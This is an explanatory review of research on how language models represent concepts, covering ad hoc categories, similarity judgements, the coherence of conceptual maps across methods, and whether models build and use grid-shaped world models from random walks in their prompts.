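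For the ad hoc categories, the static embeddings found fewer than 0.5 of the seven on average. BERT found about 1.5, and about 3 when the question came with a short story. In one story, a mother complained that her child was always losing something, which aggravated the whole family. The stories barely helped the static embeddings, but they helped BERT even though they made some of the popular answers less suitable, since a family is more likely to be aggravated about lost homework than lost teeth. The gain from context on ad hoc categories was also larger than BERT's advantage on common ones, as Barsalou's account would suggest.

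BERT's scores were still low. The best models got about one answer in 20 right for ad hoc categories and two in 20 for common ones. Ad hoc categories are harder partly because people's own answers vary more for them, as Barsalou found. BERT is also tiny by current standards, and nobody had trained it for this task.

Even a perfect score would show little about whether a model can re-sort objects. Each survey question has its own list of answers, so no object has to move from one group to another when the goal changes. Balloons and clowns also appear together in many texts, so a model could learn the association without working out what a clown needs. A better test would ask the model to sort a fixed set of objects for an unusual goal, then sort them again for a different one.

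### Is North Korea like China, or China like North Korea?

Word order can change how similar people judge two things to be. Tversky and Gati asked two groups to rate the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries, but reversed the order of each pair for the second group. Ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first, as in "North Korea is similar to China". This resembles the preference for "donkeys are like horses" over "horses are like donkeys". Reversing the order falls between the two kinds of change, because the task stays the same but the first country may determine which features people consider.

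In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the same pairs of countries to eight models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3. They tested 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature, using three wordings and four temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. They counted a combination as matching people if its similarity ratings were significantly higher with the less prominent country first and the difference disappeared when both orders appeared in one prompt. Uprety and colleagues expected people to give equal ratings in that case, because people would notice that the two questions were the same.

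They report nine matching combinations but list only eight. With a 5% threshold for significance, about five of the 96 combinations would pass the first test by chance even if order had no effect. The effect also appeared and disappeared with small changes in wording or temperature, and GPT-4 showed it in only one of its 12 combinations. This is poor evidence that these models share people's sensitivity to order. Only three of the eight models always gave equal ratings when both orders were in the same prompt. The other five sometimes gave the same pair of countries two different ratings in a single answer. This inconsistency is unwanted, though the differences could be small.

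### Fifty-two ways to rate things

These experiments measure only answers, and a model can answer two questions correctly without using the same internal state for both. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked inside language models, mainly LLaMA3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. They gave the model descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and it had to supply the word. Across a database of 1,854 objects, it gave exactly the expected word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

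Xu and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying by putting the description they would ask about into the prompt with a wrong label, such as a random capital letter. With no other examples, the model repeated the letter. As they added correct examples of other objects, it switched to the proper word. It was therefore using the other examples to work out the task, even when it could have copied an answer.

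The researchers then took the representation that the model formed just before it gave each word and used simple calculations to predict people's ratings. They did this for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by speed. A cheetah should rank near the top for speed but only in the middle for size. The predictions correlated with people's average ratings at a median of 0.82, and at more than 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations. This was good, but below the median correlation of 0.95 between the ratings of two halves of the human raters. The predictions were worst for clothes ordered by age. For most combinations, they were better than predictions from the best static word embeddings.

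The same representations sorted objects into ordinary categories with 90.6% accuracy. They did less well at picking the odd one out of three objects, matching people's choices 52.4% of the time. Guessing would score 33.3%, and people's agreement with each other set a limit of 67.7%. The representations failed most often when people had relied on colour or texture, which may be hard to learn from text alone.

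This is good evidence that a language model encodes enough about ordinary objects for them to be sorted in dozens of ways. But the researchers did the sorting, with calculations outside the model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't necessarily use these representations when they produce ordinary text. So a model might not use its information about a cheetah's speed in some tasks, even though a simple readout can find it.

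*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tests whether a model uses its internal representations to answer. In the middle and later layers of another Llama model, they found a set of directions whose structure stayed similar across layers and prompts. They removed the activity along those directions, kept only that activity, or transplanted it between prompts. For example, they took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples and added it under another set, to see whether the model would name the other concept. They conclude that the model depends on these directions for its answers.

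In that task, the answer is the concept's name, so a representation of the moon just before the model writes "moon" is very close to its output. The edits show that the model uses the representation to name things, but not that it uses the information encoded there for other goals. To test that, researchers could edit the model's representation of the cheetah so that it encodes a lower speed, then ask which animal would win a race and which could catch a gazelle. If both answers changed as predicted, the model would be using the same information about speed for both tasks.

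### Three maps of the same thirty things

The best-known test of whether a model stays consistent under different kinds of question is Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They measured structural coherence, which is how far the similarities among concepts agree when researchers measure them by different methods. The concepts were 15 tools, such as a hammer, a saw and an anvil, and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as a cobra, a gecko and a toad. There were three methods:

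- **Features:** two things are similar if they share many of the properties that people had listed for the Belgian–Dutch database, which also supplied ISC's training data.
- **Choices:** 18 people in the US each answered 200 questions about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- **Ratings:** ten people in the US rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs on a scale from 1 to 7.

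Each method produced a map of the 30 things. To compare two maps, the researchers used a squared Procrustes correlation. It allows one map to be shifted, turned and stretched or shrunk as a whole until it lies as close as possible to the other. The score is then

1 − (squared distance left between matching points / squared distance of the points from their centre).

A score of 1 means the maps have the same shape, and 0.72 means one map accounts for 72% of the variation in the other.

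The agreement between people's maps was 0.96 for features and choices, 0.84 for features and ratings, and 0.72 for choices and ratings. These values are high, given that the methods differed and the participants came from two countries and used two languages.

GPT-3 did worse. Its maps from features and choices agreed at 0.72, but its map from ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of the other two. The ratings map was also the odd one out in comparisons with people:

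| GPT-3's map | People's features | People's choices | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Choices | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

These scores depend heavily on the choice of concepts. For example, a one-dimensional map might put a hammer at −11, a saw at −9, a cobra at 9 and a gecko at 11. A second map might swap the two tools and swap the two reptiles, with the hammer at −9, the saw at −11, the cobra at 11 and the gecko at 9. The order within each group is reversed, but the two maps still score 0.96 because the gap between tools and reptiles accounts for nearly all of the distance. Suresh and colleagues note that people's maps separated the two groups strongly and showed comparatively little structure within them. The high human scores therefore support the claim that people consistently tell tools from reptiles more than they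 support finer claims, such as that people consistently place a cobra closer to a snake than to a toad.

GPT-3's success with features may have a similar explanation. It listed 580 properties, and the researchers asked it whether each one applied to each of the 30 things. It answered yes to 7,845 of the 17,400 questions, or 45%. If about half the properties suit tools and half suit reptiles, a model could reach that figure by saying yes to almost any tool property for a tool and almost any reptile property for a reptile. The resulting map would look human at this scale but contain little detail.

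### Does a model need a stable core?

Suresh and colleagues relate their results to a theory of human memory in which a conceptual core stays much the same across tasks and a separate process selects what each task needs. ISC has the same design, with a context-independent layer. A language model has no such layer, and its representation of each word depends on the surrounding text. Suresh and colleagues suggest that it may therefore lack a coherent core and organise its concepts differently whenever the question changes.

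That explanation is reasonable, but the results support it only weakly. Nearly all of the incoherence comes from one method, the ratings. Without them, GPT-3's remaining figure is 0.72, as high as the lowest human one. People's ratings also agreed less well with the other two methods than those methods did with each other. To rate things on a scale from 1 to 7, a model has to use the numbers consistently across hundreds of separate questions, and it could fail at that even if its knowledge of toads and hammers never changed. The human ratings came from ten people, whose combined judgements were very reliable.

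Suresh and colleagues also used a very old model, the DaVinci version of GPT-3, which belongs to the first generation of large language models. They gave the choices and ratings to two smaller models from Google as well. Both picked an alligator over a spanner as closer in meaning to a shovel, and one once answered "dangerous", which wasn't an option. Mistakes like these suggest that the models had trouble with the task itself, though an unstable concept of a shovel is also a possible cause.

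The researchers also had some models reason step by step before answering. This moved the models' maps closer to people's, but it made only some of the models more self-consistent, and none came near the human level of consistency. The lack of step-by-step reasoning therefore did not fully explain the incoherence. Still, changing the prompt reduced it in some models, which suggests that those models have some underlying structure that reasoning helps them use.

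Dependence on context doesn't rule out a stable core either. The text around a word can change which stored information a model uses without changing its weights. Xu and colleagues found some evidence for this in LLaMA3-70B. They compared the similarities the model formed among objects under different sets of examples with those it formed after 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. Most of the structure was therefore present after a single example, and with more examples it became nearly independent of which ones the prompt contained. The task format never changed, however, so the study doesn't show whether the structure would also stay stable under a new kind of question.

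### What newer models add

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-method comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether current models are as coherent as people in this sense, and we can't infer this from GPT-3's result.

The closest recent study, *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common nouns. In one task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Each noun had 313 of these questions, enough to compare it with every other noun in the set. In the second task, the model saw a noun alone and wrote five words it associated with the noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun. Using more than 17.5 million trials in total, they compared the similarities between nouns implied by each kind of answer with the similarities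 in the model's hidden states.

The choices matched the hidden states much better than the free associations did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of data each task produces. The choices cover every pair of nouns, while free associations are spread over an open vocabulary, so the answers for two nouns seldom overlap even when the nouns are related. The same network can therefore produce a good map of its concepts by one method and a poor one by another, even if the concepts haven't changed. The same could be true of GPT-3's ratings.

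The study also found that a model's choices helped predict similarities among its hidden states for words left out of the analysis, and did so better than standard word embeddings or the average of the other models could alone. The choices therefore contain information about how that model organises its concepts, which would be hard to explain if it organised them anew for every question.

Other recent work compares models with people using one method at a time, so it can't measure coherence. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) collected 35,000 choices about 128 objects from each of 77 open-weight models. Models trained to follow instructions had more human-like maps, while the number of parameters made little difference. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared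 neural semantic representations* (2026) found an effect of size when five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words on ten dimensions. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's, though not equally on every dimension, and size accounted for only about 16% of the variation. If training to follow instructions matters as much as the first study suggests, a model may look incoherent because it handles some formats badly, and later training could fix that without changing what it has learned about the objects.

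### Good categories, poor examples

Language models might also get the categories right but lose the detail that makes them useful. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (ICLR 2026), Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and so lose nuance. They tested more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s.

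The researchers first grouped the items by their embeddings and compared the groups with people's categories. A score of 0 meant the match was no better than chance, and 1 meant the groups were identical. Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for representations from each model's best layer. A version of BERT with 340 million parameters scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

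The researchers then checked whether the embeddings reflected how typical each item was of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, so they checked whether the embedding of "robin" was closer to that of "bird" than the embedding of "penguin" was. For most of the large modern models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.15, compared with 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality than the static embeddings.

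We can't determine whether a modern language model discards context-dependent nuance from its static embeddings. A static embedding is a word's entry in the model's input table, before any layer has used the rest of the text, so it has no context to preserve or discard. The comparison with word2vec and GloVe is also unfair, because those methods have no later layers and must store everything they learn about a word in its embedding. A large language model can store most of that information in its later layers.

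Shani and colleagues also tested the later layers, using words in fixed prompts, which is better evidence. But they still measured typicality by the distance between an item and the name of its category. A model could represent that robins are small, fly and sing, and use those facts when someone asks about typical birds, without placing "robin" especially near "bird". Xu and colleagues found that representations from a model of the same general type predicted people's ratings on dozens of finer distinctions, such as the speed of animals. A direct test would ask the models which birds are more typical and compare the answers with the embeddings. Barsalou found that typicality can change with context, so one distance per item could not capture it completely even in people.

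### How to score compression

The claim about compression rests on a formula that adds two costs:

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × (average squared distance of each item from the centre of its group).

The first term, *I*(*X*; *C*), is how much knowing an item's group reveals about which item it is, measured in bits. For *N* items in groups of sizes *n*<sub>*c*</sub>, it equals

log<sub>2</sub> *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n*<sub>*c*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *n*<sub>*c*</sub>.

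Putting every item in one big group makes the first term zero, but the group's members may be far apart. Giving every item its own group makes the distances zero, but the first term is then as large as possible. A lower total therefore means a better balance between having few groups and keeping them tight. Shani and colleagues set β to 1 and found that the groups they derived from the models' embeddings always had a lower *L* than people's categories. They take this as a sign that models are geared towards statistical efficiency, while people keep richer concepts that suit flexible reasoning.

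An example with four objects from the burning house shows why the comparison is unfair. Suppose a model's embeddings put the paperbacks at 0, the photo album at 1, the boiler at 9 and the exercise bike at 10. Grouping neighbours puts the two kinds of book in one group and the two machines in the other. Each group has two members, so the first term is 1 bit. The average squared distance is 0.25, for a total of 1.25. If the owner is holding a garage sale, the groups are instead the paperbacks and the bike, to sell, and the album and the boiler, to keep. The first term is still 1 bit, but the average squared distance rises to 20.5, for a total of 21.5.

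The second grouping scores badly because it doesn't follow the distances in the embeddings, so its score doesn't measure how nuanced the owner's concepts are. Shani and colleagues formed the models' groups with k-means, which is designed to reduce the same squared distances that the formula uses. If they measured people's categories in the same embeddings, the k-means groups should score better than categories people formed for any other reason. The formula would also rate almost any ad hoc category as inefficient, even one made by a model that sorted the objects correctly for the sale.

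Shani and colleagues also found no clear relation between *L* and ability. Across models, *L*'s correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.20. They conclude that efficient compression doesn't make a model more capable. It is also possible that *L* mostly measures how tightly the embeddings cluster, which may have little to do with how the model uses its concepts.

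## Can a language model build a new world model from its prompt and use it?

A prompt can describe a world that exists nowhere else, so a language model can't rely on memorized text from training. Suppose a prompt lists which rooms of an unfamiliar house connect, then asks which room lies two doors beyond the kitchen. Without any fine-tuning for this question, the model has to work out the layout from the prompt and use it to find an answer the prompt doesn't state.

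### Ordinary words on a hidden grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a new world from 16 common words. They placed the words, including "apple", "bird", "milk" and "opera", at random on a four-by-four grid. Then they generated a random walk on the grid, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right, and listed the word on each square visited. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, received only this list and had to predict the next word. Any grid neighbour of the last word was a valid answer, so they scored the model by the total probability it gave to all the neighbours.

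To see how the model represented the words, the researchers averaged its activity for each word over the last 50 words of the list, then plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list grew to 1,400 words, the plot for a late layer came to look like the grid. In another test, the researchers put ten fruits and vegetables on a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in the model's sixth layer but on opposite sides in the 26th, as they were on the ring.

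The model sometimes represented the new layout alongside the one it already knew. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a different order, the usual order still dominated the plot, and the new ring appeared only along the third and fourth directions. The model learned to predict neighbours on the new ring anyway. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that a prompt can also override the arrangement from training when it directly contradicts it.

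### Measuring how well a map fits

Park and colleagues measured the fit between representations and layout with Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours on the layout have similar representations. The normalised version divides this by the spread of all the words:

normalised energy = Σ *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> |**h**<sub>*i*</sub> − **h**<sub>*j*</sub>|² / Σ |**h**<sub>*i*</sub> − **h**<sub>*j*</sub>|².

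Here **h**<sub>*i*</sub> is the average representation of word *i*, and *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over every pair of words.

For example, four words could form a ring in the order apple, milk, sand, opera and back to apple. The ring has four pairs of neighbours and two pairs of opposites. The table shows four ways a model might represent the words.

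| Arrangement | Sum over neighbours | Sum over all pairs | Normalised energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words equally far apart, at a squared distance of 2 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Corners of a square with sides of 1, in ring order | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| The same square with milk and sand swapped | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Apple and milk at one point, sand and opera at another, 1 apart | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

No arrangement of this ring can have an energy below 0.50. But the last row also reaches 0.50 without looking like a ring, so low energy does not guarantee that the map has the right shape, and it is useful to check the plots too.

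In Llama, energy reached its lowest point shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learned the structure first and then used it to make valid predictions.

They also considered whether the model was just copying. They imagined a simple copier that can name a word's neighbours as soon as it has seen the word once. If the list consists of *l* random draws from *n* words, the chance that it includes a given word is

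1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*l*</sup>,

or about 87% after 100 draws from 50 words. The model's accuracy rose slowly and then faster, which did not fit this curve or the curve for a copier that needs to see each word twice. However, a copying mechanism that became more reliable with repetition could produce a different curve from either of these.

### How copying can draw a map

In March 2026, other researchers argued that copying could explain both the predictions and the map. A transformer moves information between words through components called attention heads, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the representation of the next. Induction heads use this information to find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve the word that followed. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model can predict "bird" the next time it reads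 "apple". Every step of a random walk goes to a neighbour, so any word retrieved this way is a valid answer, and the model can predict it without using the grid's layout.

The researchers tested this by switching off attention heads. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, the model's predictions became much worse, but the plot of its representations still looked like a grid. So a grid-shaped representation is not enough for good predictions. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, both the predictions and the grid broke down. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random did little harm.

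The four-word ring shows how previous-token heads could draw a map by accident. Let each word start as a separate direction, so that all four are equally far apart and the normalised energy is 0.67. In a random walk around the ring, the word before "apple" is "milk" half the time and "opera" the other half. If a head adds the previous word to the current one, the average representations of "apple" and "milk" become

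apple + ½ milk + ½ opera, and milk + ½ apple + ½ sand.

The squared distance between these neighbours falls from 2 to 1, while the squared distance between the opposites "apple" and "sand" stays at 2, because both contain the same amounts of "milk" and "opera". The energy therefore falls to 0.50. The averages now lie at the corners of a square, which is a perfect map of the ring, even though the head only copied the previous word.

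The researchers got a similar result when they mixed 16 random vectors with their neighbours on the four-by-four grid. In Llama itself, the representation of "math" just after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words, as this explanation predicts. But real attention heads transform what they copy. Previous-token heads also work from the start of the list, while the grid becomes clear only after many words. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation does not account for this delay.

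### Is the map more than a by-product?

Ransome (2026, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*) tried to reconcile the two accounts by removing the map. Using ten walks on the same grid, Ransome found three directions that accounted for 93.3% of the variation in the resulting maps, then erased the model's activity along them. The probability the model assigned to valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Erasing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off 32 copying heads without erasing the map reduced it to 28%, and doing both reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance.

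Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part, but not all, of how the copying heads help the model. However, the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model was using the map. The erased directions are the ones along which the words differ most, so erasing them may have made it harder for the model to tell which word it had just read. Erasing random directions would not have this effect.

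*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* looked for predictions that copying could not explain. The researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 walks of about 1,000 words on a six-by-six grid, then tested it on short new walks. Seeing the exact test walk once beforehand barely changed its predictions, which the researchers take as evidence that it was not relying only on copying. But induction heads can recall pairs of words without recalling whole sequences. The grid allows 120 steps, so each would already have appeared about eight times, and one more appearance should make little difference.

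A more convincing test by the same researchers used a hidden four-by-four grid with four related words on each square, such as four animals or four foods. At each step of the walk, the model saw one of that square's four words at random. The researchers left out every step between certain words on neighbouring squares, so the model never saw those words together. It still favoured the missing neighbours over words from non-adjacent squares, though less strongly than it favoured neighbours it had seen together.

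Recalling exact pairs can't produce this result, but a looser kind of copying might, because the words on each square had similar meanings. Suppose "bread" had followed "cat" but never "dog". An attention head with nearly identical representations of "dog" and "cat" would still retrieve "bread" after "dog". Using unrelated words on each square would have ruled this out. The researchers also did not intervene on the model, so they did not show that it used its representation of the grid.

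In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of walks on a grid and a ring, and found both layouts in its activity, along separate directions. They then copied the model's activity at the last word of a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. Doing this in the late layers switched the model's preference almost completely to the word's neighbours on the grid. It even raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the ring prompt.

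Activity that close to the output may already contain answers that the model recalled from the grid prompt, so transplanting it could just transplant those answers. The researchers also tried adding the average difference between grid and ring activity, computed from other prompts. This moved the model's preference about 45% of the way towards the grid, but it worked much less well for neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown together. A version of normalised energy, which should fall as the model's map improves, rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew longer. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model copies and infers the layout at the same time, which is plausible but hard to confirm with a task that copying alone can solve.

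### Two steps down

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, designed a task that requires more than recalling neighbours, to test whether a model uses its map (the map is deployable) or only encodes it (the map is inert). The same map could be deployable for predicting the next word of a walk and inert for every other question about the grid.

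Here is a small version of their task. A model reads a long random walk over these nine words, without seeing the grid:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | apple | lamp | coin |
| **Centre** | bird | rope | salt |
| **Bottom** | milk | fork | drum |

The prompt then gives two examples, "apple → milk" and "coin → drum", followed by "lamp" for the model to complete. The rule is to move two squares down, so the answer is "fork". The model can't copy this pair from the walk, because "fork" never comes straight after "lamp" there. It could link the two words through "rope", which is next to both, but "bird" and "salt" are also two steps from "lamp". To choose correctly, the model has to recognise that both examples connect opposite edges of the grid, and that "fork" sits between "milk" and "drum". It also has to get the direction from the examples, because the random walk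 would look the same with the grid upside down.

Lepori and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, three from the Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2. They used grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, with 1,000 random arrangements for each test. For each model and layout, they chose the walk length at which distances between representations best matched distances on the layout, so the models had their best maps available when answering the questions.

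They still did badly. Their best scores were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid, for moving one or two squares down. Even these scores are weak evidence that the models used the map. For one square down, picking a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time. For two squares down, the prompt showed six of the eight possible pairs as examples. These pairs and the question use 13 of the grid's 16 words, and the answer is one of the other three, so a model that guessed among those three would also be right 33% of the time.

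The models might have failed because they could not work out the rule from examples, so Lepori and colleagues also tried telling them the coordinates of every word in the grid. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid. Difficulty working out the rule therefore explains only part of the failure.

They also measured the energy of the same words in the walk and in the examples. The words fitted the grid less well in the examples, so the structure had partly faded at the point where the model needed it to work out the rule. We would expect this if the map were a by-product of copying the previous word. In the walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, but in the examples, "apple" follows a label such as "Input:". The averages for the examples may also be noisier, because each word appears there only a few times.

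The models struggled even to predict the next word when the walk was in a user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, although only an instruction and some formatting markers came in between. They predicted it reliably when they could continue the walk directly. The words' representations fitted the layout about equally well in both versions. An induction head matches the word the model has just read to earlier copies of it, so it may fail when the model has just read a formatting marker. Longer walks did not help in either task.

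### Showing a model how to use its map

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* reports that models performed better, without further training, when they first saw complete worked problems from other worlds. Each worked problem had its own random walk, examples of the rule and a final answer, with the words in different places on the grid. The researchers excluded questions whose answer had appeared exactly two words before or after the word in question, so a model could not succeed by copying a word from two places away.

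The main tests compared prompts with up to 32 demonstrations on five layouts, using three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy improved for every model and layout, even when the demonstrations used a different layout from the question. In an earlier attempt by Lepori and colleagues, three demonstrations were not enough for good performance, but those demonstrations kept every word in the same place.

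The demonstrations did not improve the models' representation of the walk. Probes identified which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, and the normalised energy hardly changed. Encoding the structure was not enough for success, as in the reversal task, where models often encoded the hidden rule but failed to apply it.

Demonstrations did change how the models used the map. Erasing the directions that encoded the layout reduced the probability of the correct answer more than erasing the same number of unrelated directions, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the words in the examples also fitted the layout better, so the structure faded less where the model had to use it. In the middle and later layers, the models attended relatively more to the walk and less to the examples.

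Adding demonstrations also changed which directions in the model's activity encoded the map. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed to decode the map from prompts without them. The researchers suggest the new directions make the map easier for the rest of the network to read. They have not shown that this change in directions causes the improvement, since the demonstrations change many other things about the prompt.

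Part of the gain also comes from shortcuts. The researchers acknowledge that models can learn from the demonstrations to rule out candidates, for example by noticing that the answer is never a word from an earlier example. Still, the erasure experiments are good evidence that a model with the same weights and the same walk can leave a map mostly unused under one prompt and partly use it under another.

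### What written-out reasoning adds

Lepori and colleagues also gave their task to OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. With walks of 1,500 words, or 1,500 pairs of neighbours for the lines, many of them did much better than the open models. Some had partial success on lines, but accuracy dropped sharply on grids. These models are several generations old, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

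When the prompt stated the grid outright, both Gemini models scored close to 100%, so they could work out the rule and apply it. They had trouble inferring the grid from the walk. The researchers also asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, and accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong places. Both models did fairly well but not perfectly. On the main task, the models scored higher when they were told the grid's size and that the examples linked positions on it, but they still made errors.

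The way a transformer passes information between layers may help explain why a model can encode a map without being able to use it. Each layer can read only what the layers before it have computed for earlier words. If a map of the walk formed only in layer 26 of a 32-layer model, the model could not use it to process the examples until layer 27, which would leave six layers to find the rule, apply it and choose an answer. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the information available to earlier layers might help.

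A model can get around this limit by writing down what it works out. Once it has written "rope is below lamp", it can process that sentence from its first layer onward, like any other part of the text. It can also take the steps one at a time, first finding the word below "lamp" and then the word below that. The Gemini models' near-perfect scores with a stated grid suggest that they could do the rest of the task once the layout was in the text.

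When Lepori and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, its performance often fell. But switching off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash had mixed results, and the model did much better in some tests. They speculate that, without written reasoning, Flash may have relied on its internal representations instead of a faulty written argument.

A model that succeeds by writing out intermediate steps might not use its internal map. It could list pairs of neighbours from the walk and assemble the grid from that list. It would then have built a world model from the prompt and used it for a new task, but the world model would be partly in the text it wrote. Researchers could test whether the model relies on that text by swapping two words in the written grid and checking whether its answers to several questions change to match.
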